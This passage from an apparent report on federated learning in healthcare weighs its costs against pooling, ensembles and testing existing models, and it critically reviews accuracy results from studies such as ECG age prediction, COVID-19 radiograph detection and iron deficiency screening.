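All sites in a network need compatible software, so one urgent correction can require work at every hospital. RACOON's engineers installed such corrections in joint sessions with local IT staff. If ten hospitals each need half a staff day per update and the software has four updates a year, updating takes 20 staff days a year, not counting time spent investigating faults or reviewing the security of each new version.

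When one hospital's records change format, someone has to correct the program that prepares them. If the shared model needs a new input, all ten hospitals have to change their programs. Gorkhali and Shrestha recommend recording the software version, settings, participating sites and local test results for every round, so that engineers can find out what changed when accuracy falls.

They also recommend releasing a new model to a small pilot group first, then monitoring it at each hospital, because an overall average could hide a decline at one rural hospital. Any medical model would need much of this work, including one trained on pooled data. The additional cost of a federation comes from maintaining a training system and a data program at every site.

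Grants often end before these costs do. MELLODDY planned for this by preparing a service that would charge other drug companies for its technology, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Hospitals could share the costs through an annual fee, but they need to agree on it before the grant runs out.

### Pooling, testing and other alternatives

A hospital group should compare the cost of joint training with the cost of simpler ways to reach the same goal. The hospitals could pool their records in a secure research environment, a protected computer system where approved researchers can work with data but cannot freely copy it out. They could also test an existing model at each hospital without training it further, or train separate models and combine their predictions, which Bujotzek and colleagues call an ensemble.

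| | Joint training | Pooling | Testing one model at each site | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | At each hospital | In one protected system | At each hospital | At each hospital |
| Main computing cost | A training computer at each site and a server | One large system | A modest computer at each site | A training computer at each site |
| Model transfers for ten hospitals and a 100 MB model | 80 GB | None between hospitals | 1 GB | 10 GB |
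| Main approval | Training at each site and sharing updates | Release of records by each site | Local use of records and release of results | Local training and sharing of each model |
| Coordination during the work | Every round | Mostly while collecting data | Once per test | Once, after training |
| Result | One shared model | One shared model | A measure of how well the model works at each site | Several models used together |

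Pooling records can mean transferring more data than sending a model between hospitals. By 2023, RACOON had collected more than 16,000 chest CT scans. At an assumed 250 MB each, they would total about 4 TB, 50 times the traffic in the joint training example. Tables of blood tests would be much smaller. But once the records are in one place, one team can clean them and repeat an experiment overnight.

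The earlier version of the UK COVID-19 test allows a rough comparison. Hospitals removed identifying details from their records and sent the data to a secure server at the University of Oxford. The federated version avoided central storage of the training records, but hospital staff still had to select them and remove identifying details. It also required devices at every site and a server to combine the models.

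Pooling the data is likely to cost less when the hospitals already share a research environment and their lawyers accept the transfer. Joint training makes more sense when the law or a hospital's policy rules out a transfer, or when the hospitals already have a network like RACOON's. With either approach, reusing existing agreements and systems may save the most.

Testing a model takes less work than training it jointly, but it still requires preparation. Bedfordshire Hospitals tested the COVID-19 models without helping to train them, and its staff still had to extract the same measurements as the other sites. The server supplied the values used to fill gaps in the data and the threshold for calling a result positive, both averaged from the three training sites.

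Soltan and colleagues then transferred the hospital group's data to the server and repeated the Bedfordshire test centrally to check that the federated system had calculated the results correctly. This transfer does not match the University of Oxford's statement that patient data never left the hospitals' premises. A federation that wants to keep all records local could run the same check on artificial data.

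An ensemble needs only one exchange of models. Each of ten hospitals uploads its 100 MB model and downloads the other nine, for a total of 10 GB. No hospital has to wait for another during training, and a failed run affects only one site. But each prediction takes about ten times as much computing as it would with a single model, and every partner receives each hospital's individual model. Secure aggregation cannot hide those models, because the ensemble runs each one separately.

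Bujotzek and colleagues compared how accurately jointly trained models, local models and ensembles outlined lung abnormalities, and concluded that the benefits of joint training "clearly justify the investment". To decide whether it does, a hospital would also have to know how many staff days each method takes and how much a better outline helps patients.

For many hospital groups, it is sensible to test a suitable existing model before paying to train one together. If the model works well at every site, they can avoid the cost of joint training. If it fails at some sites, they can reuse much of the work for joint training, because they will already have extracted records, matched fields and obtained some of the approvals.

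## What hospitals gain in accuracy

A hospital that helps pay for a federation usually expects a better model. Studies measure the improvement in three ways, and a federation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

| Comparison | What researchers compare with the federated model | What the result tells a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Home | The hospital's own model, on the hospital's own patients | Whether joining helps the patients it already treats |
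| Away | The same local model, on other hospitals' patients | Whether joint training gives a model that works more widely |
| Pooled | A model trained on everyone's records in one place, on the same test patients | How much accuracy the partners lose by keeping records apart |

The home comparison matters most to a hospital that already has enough data to train a model. A clinic with no model of its own cares more about the away comparison, because it will use a model trained on other hospitals' patients. The pooled comparison affects the decision only if the partners could pool their records.

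### Predicting age from ECGs

In the ECG study that Hoang and colleagues ran on APPFLx, results differed between tests on a site's own data and tests on the other site's data. The Argonne site held 80,328 recordings from a public collection, and the Broad Institute site held 41,426 from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and actual age, so lower is better.

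| Model | Argonne's test recordings | Broad's test recordings | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne's own | 109.95 | 224.48 | 149.33 |
| Broad's own | 225.41 | 38.93 | 161.28 |
| Federated | 125.00 | 41.70 | 96.35 |

The federated model had by far the lowest average error, but each site's own model was more accurate on that site's data. After taking square roots to convert the figures to years, the federated model's typical error was 11.2 years at Argonne, compared with 10.5 for the local model, and 6.5 years at Broad, compared with 6.2. On the other site's data, each local model was off by about 15 years.

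The average favours the federated model because it counts each local model's results on a collection that the model never saw in training. In practice, each site could simply use its own model. With 7,905 test recordings at Argonne and 4,143 at Broad, the average error would then be

$$\frac{7{,}905 \times 109.95 + 4{,}143 \times 38.93}{12{,}048} \approx 85.5$$

This is lower than the federated model's 96.35. For these two sites, joint training was worthwhile only if they wanted one model that worked on both kinds of recording.

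The abstract describes the federated models as better than "centralized training models", but neither of the article's case studies reports a model trained on pooled data.

### COVID-19 detection and local fine-tuning

In the COVID-19 study, one site used chest radiographs from MIDRC, a public American collection, and the other used the University of Chicago's own. The figures are AUCs.

| Model | MIDRC test images | Chicago test images |
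|---|---|---|
| MIDRC's own | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Chicago's own | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Federated | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Federated, then fine-tuned at each site | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Joint training alone lowered the AUC on the MIDRC images from 0.80 to 0.69 and did not improve results on Chicago's. Hoang and colleagues attribute the drop to large differences between the two collections. COVID-19 patients accounted for 45% of the MIDRC test images and 11% of Chicago's.

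Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on one hospital's data, giving each hospital its own version. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned only the weights in the batch normalisation layers, making 40 more passes through each site's validation images (2,056 from MIDRC and 5,569 from Chicago). This restored the AUC on the MIDRC images to 0.79 and raised Chicago's to 0.84.

The article reports no local model that was fine-tuned in the same way. Chicago's improvement from 0.67 to 0.84 therefore combines the effects of joint training, extra training and extra labelled images. Fine-tuning Chicago's own model on the same 5,569 images would separate the effect of joint training from the other two. If that model also reached 0.84, the federation would have added nothing to performance at Chicago.

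The local model may have been poorly trained. It reached only 0.67 after learning from 26,047 images, yet fine-tuning a small part of the federated network on about a fifth as many images raised its score by 0.17. For MIDRC, federation and fine-tuning together produced a model about as good as the one it already had.

A hospital can also fine-tune a model trained elsewhere without joining a federation. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) cites work in which researchers moved models trained at Stanford Medicine to hospitals in Boston and Toronto. With further training on local data, the models quickly matched the best local performance. A fair test of a federation would include a comparison with such a model, fine-tuned on the same local records.

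### Iron deficiency at 25 donation centres

Zhang and colleagues, who built FLA3, the platform that checks approvals during training, report the most favourable home results. They used 54,446 blood samples from 35,315 people in INTERVAL, an English trial of how often donors can safely give blood. They divided the samples among 25 simulated sites, one for each donation centre. Their model predicted iron deficiency from a full blood count, a routine test.

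The researchers trained the model with FedMAP, which they developed for sites whose data differ. Each centre trains its own version of the model, and FedMAP penalises versions that move too far from what the centres have learned together. The model therefore adapts to each centre's data during training rather than in a later step.

The mean AUC was 0.845 for local models and 0.872 for federated models, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.036). Given 1,000 pairs of donors, each with one donor who is iron-deficient and one who is not, the federated models would rank about 27 more pairs correctly than the local models.

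Twenty-four of the 25 centres improved. The other, which had the best local model (AUC 0.898), did slightly worse. Centres with weaker local models gained most, and differences between regions shrank. The lowest regional median rose from 0.759 to 0.844, while the highest rose from 0.876 to 0.909.

Centres with lower local AUCs tended to gain more (correlation −0.74), but this figure somewhat exaggerates the pattern. The gain is the federated AUC minus the local AUC, so a centre whose local model did badly by chance appears to gain more. The correlation is also with the local model's performance, not the centre's size, although small centres may often have weaker models.

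A model trained on the pooled samples also scored 0.872. This does not quite prove that the centres lost no accuracy by keeping their samples apart, because the federated method adapted to each centre and the pooled model did not. A pooled model with local fine-tuning might have scored higher.

### Joint training compared with pooled records

The broadest evidence comes from *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 160 studies and 8,149 comparisons. About four fifths of the 710 models reviewed used federated learning, and most of the others used related methods without a central server.

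| Measure | Decentralised model beat the local one | Pooled model beat the decentralised one |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% of comparisons | 51% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 78% |
| Dice score, the overlap between two outlines | 72% | 78% |

When both the pooled and the decentralised model scored at least 0.80 and the pooled model scored higher, its median advantage was only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the measure.

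Pooled training has a clear advantage in accuracy but almost none in AUC, and Diniz and colleagues suggest that calibration is part of the reason. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, while accuracy also depends on the threshold for calling a result positive. Suppose a federated model overestimates the risk of every patient at hospital 1 by 10 percentage points. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but with an alarm threshold of 20%, patients whose actual risk is 10% to 20% set off the alarm. The hospital can correct this by choosing a threshold based on its own patients, without retraining the model.

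The review's summary percentages for local models need care because they do not separate tests on a site's own data from tests on other sites' data, where a local model usually does much worse. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* (Das, Rafiei and colleagues, 2026), for example, simulated a federation of 27 countries to predict who was physically inactive. Each country's model was tested on people from all 27 countries, so the average local AUC of 0.69, against 0.71 for the federated model, is little help in judging whether a country would gain on its own population. The pooled model in the same study had the highest accuracy, 84% against 78% for the federated one, but the lowest AUC, 0.66.

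Diniz and colleagues did not assess publication bias, and researchers may be less likely to publish results from a federation that failed. Some articles also contributed far more comparisons than others, but excluding the largest contributors changed most percentages by less than ten points.

A federated model can match a pooled one and still be of little use. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) tested both kinds of model on 26 clinics that had not taken part in training. Mean AUCs were about 0.53 to 0.60 for the federated models and 0.54 to 0.62 for the pooled ones (0.5 is chance). The similarity is good evidence for the paper's conclusion that the software trains correctly, but a hospital would have no reason to use models this close to chance.

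### How many studies involve a real deployment

The common estimate that about 5% of federated learning studies in healthcare involve a real deployment comes from *Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Of the 612 articles it reviewed, published up to August 2023, 5.2%, or about 32, applied federated learning in real life. Most of the rest were proofs of concept.

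A newer review, *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026), gives a lower figure of 3.2%, or 25 real deployments among 772 studies in the medical database PubMed. It covers later years but found fewer deployments in total, so the two reviews must have searched different sources or defined deployment differently. The lower figure therefore does not show that deployment has become rarer.

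Both figures are shares of published research, so they leave out networks that publish nothing. A study can also count as a deployment even if no doctor has used the model. Pitsik and colleagues report that real deployments generally performed almost as well as training on pooled data, but this comparison doesn't show whether each hospital did better than it would have alone.

### Results from separate institutions

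Utrecht and Heidelberg trained a federated model by exchanging weights through cloud storage. Ding and colleagues compared it with each centre's local model on nine organs in children's CT scans. Each local model did well at its own centre but significantly worse at the other, on four to seven organs. At each centre, the federated model matched the local model on at least seven organs. Its mean Dice score across the two centres was only 0.003 to 0.007 higher than those of the local models.

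Small average gains can hide errors that matter to a particular patient. Sixteen of the tested patients had only one kidney. The federated model drew a kidney that was not there in two cases, compared with three for Utrecht's model and ten for Heidelberg's. But it missed the left kidney completely in three scans from two children. The test sets had 35 patients in Utrecht and 15 in Heidelberg, so a few unusual children can change the result for an organ.

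Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues also found small differences in their 2026 study of Danish and Norwegian registry data, *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict which patients would die within a year of surgery.

| Model | AUC on Danish patients | AUC on Norwegian patients |
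|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Norwegian | 0.784 | 0.802 |
| Federated | 0.805 | 0.791 |

The title's claim that federated learning "improves generalizability" rests on small differences in AUC. The federated model's AUC differed by 0.014 between the countries, compared with 0.015 for the Danish model and 0.018 for the Norwegian one. These gaps differ by at most 0.004, far less than the uncertainty in the AUCs, which is about 0.02 to 0.03 in either direction. For practical purposes, the federated model performed the same as the Danish one, and Norway did slightly better with its own model. The system ran on a local network segment, so the study did not test a connection between two countries' hospital networks.

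More results may come from DataTools4Heart, an EU-funded project testing its platform on real cardiology records at seven hospitals in seven countries. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*, published on 29 September 2026, describes work on missing values and coding errors but gives no accuracy results.

### What simulated federations leave out

In a simulation, researchers divide data they already hold into artificial sites. They can repeat an experiment exactly, change one setting at a time and train a model on the pooled data for comparison. Hospitals in a real federation often cannot train that pooled model, because they formed the federation to avoid collecting the records in one place.

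The main weakness is that the artificial sites often share definitions and equipment that real hospitals do not. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) used data from one institution to simulate hospitals with different patient ages, disease rates and sizes. The paper argues that these differences match those between real hospitals, but acknowledges that it could not simulate differences in diagnostic criteria or measurement. If one hospital records heart disease after an abnormal exercise test and another only after imaging the arteries, the same patient can have a different label in each, a difference that dividing one hospital's records by age does not reproduce.

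Even data from many hospitals may be unusually uniform. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026) describes a study of 31 hospitals in which joint training came close to pooled training, but the records all came from eICU, a public database where they were already in a common format. It also describes a study in which joint training beat local training at five hospitals, all in one health system. The INTERVAL samples came from a single trial with one protocol.

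Simulations also assume that every site takes part. In practice, hospitals with poor records or few engineers may never join, and some sites go offline or lose their approval, so real gains could be smaller than simulated ones. Gains could also be larger when models are tested on other hospitals' data, because local models may do even worse there when the hospitals really differ.

### What a large hospital can expect

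A large hospital with good records may not get a more accurate model for its current patients from federated learning. In the INTERVAL simulation, the centre with the best local model was the only one that lost accuracy. In the ECG study, squared error was 14% higher at Argonne, the larger site, and 7% higher at Broad. Utrecht had almost three times as many scans as Heidelberg, and the federated model was about as good as Utrecht's own on most organs. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* recommends that hospitals with little data start from a federated model and rely more on local training as their records accumulate.

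Partners can still supply kinds of patients that a large hospital lacks. All of Utrecht's scans showed children lying on their backs, while Heidelberg had 32 scans of children lying on their left side. More scans of the same kind from Utrecht would not have filled that gap, but Utrecht could have filled much of it alone by rotating its own images during training. When Ding and colleagues trained without such rotations, even the federated model failed on positions that neither centre had used.

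The away comparison gives a large hospital a stronger reason to join if it plans to use one model at several branches, take over another hospital or offer the model to others. The hospital may also want to help smaller partners, whose patients are likely to gain more.

A hospital that joins can limit the risk to its own patients by continuing to train a local model and using whichever of the local and federated models performs better on them. It should fine-tune both models on the same data, then compare them on patients neither has seen. The comparison needs many patients. If 100 of 1,000 test patients have the condition, an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about ±0.05. Testing both models on the same patients gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but a gain of 0.01 could still easily be due to chance.
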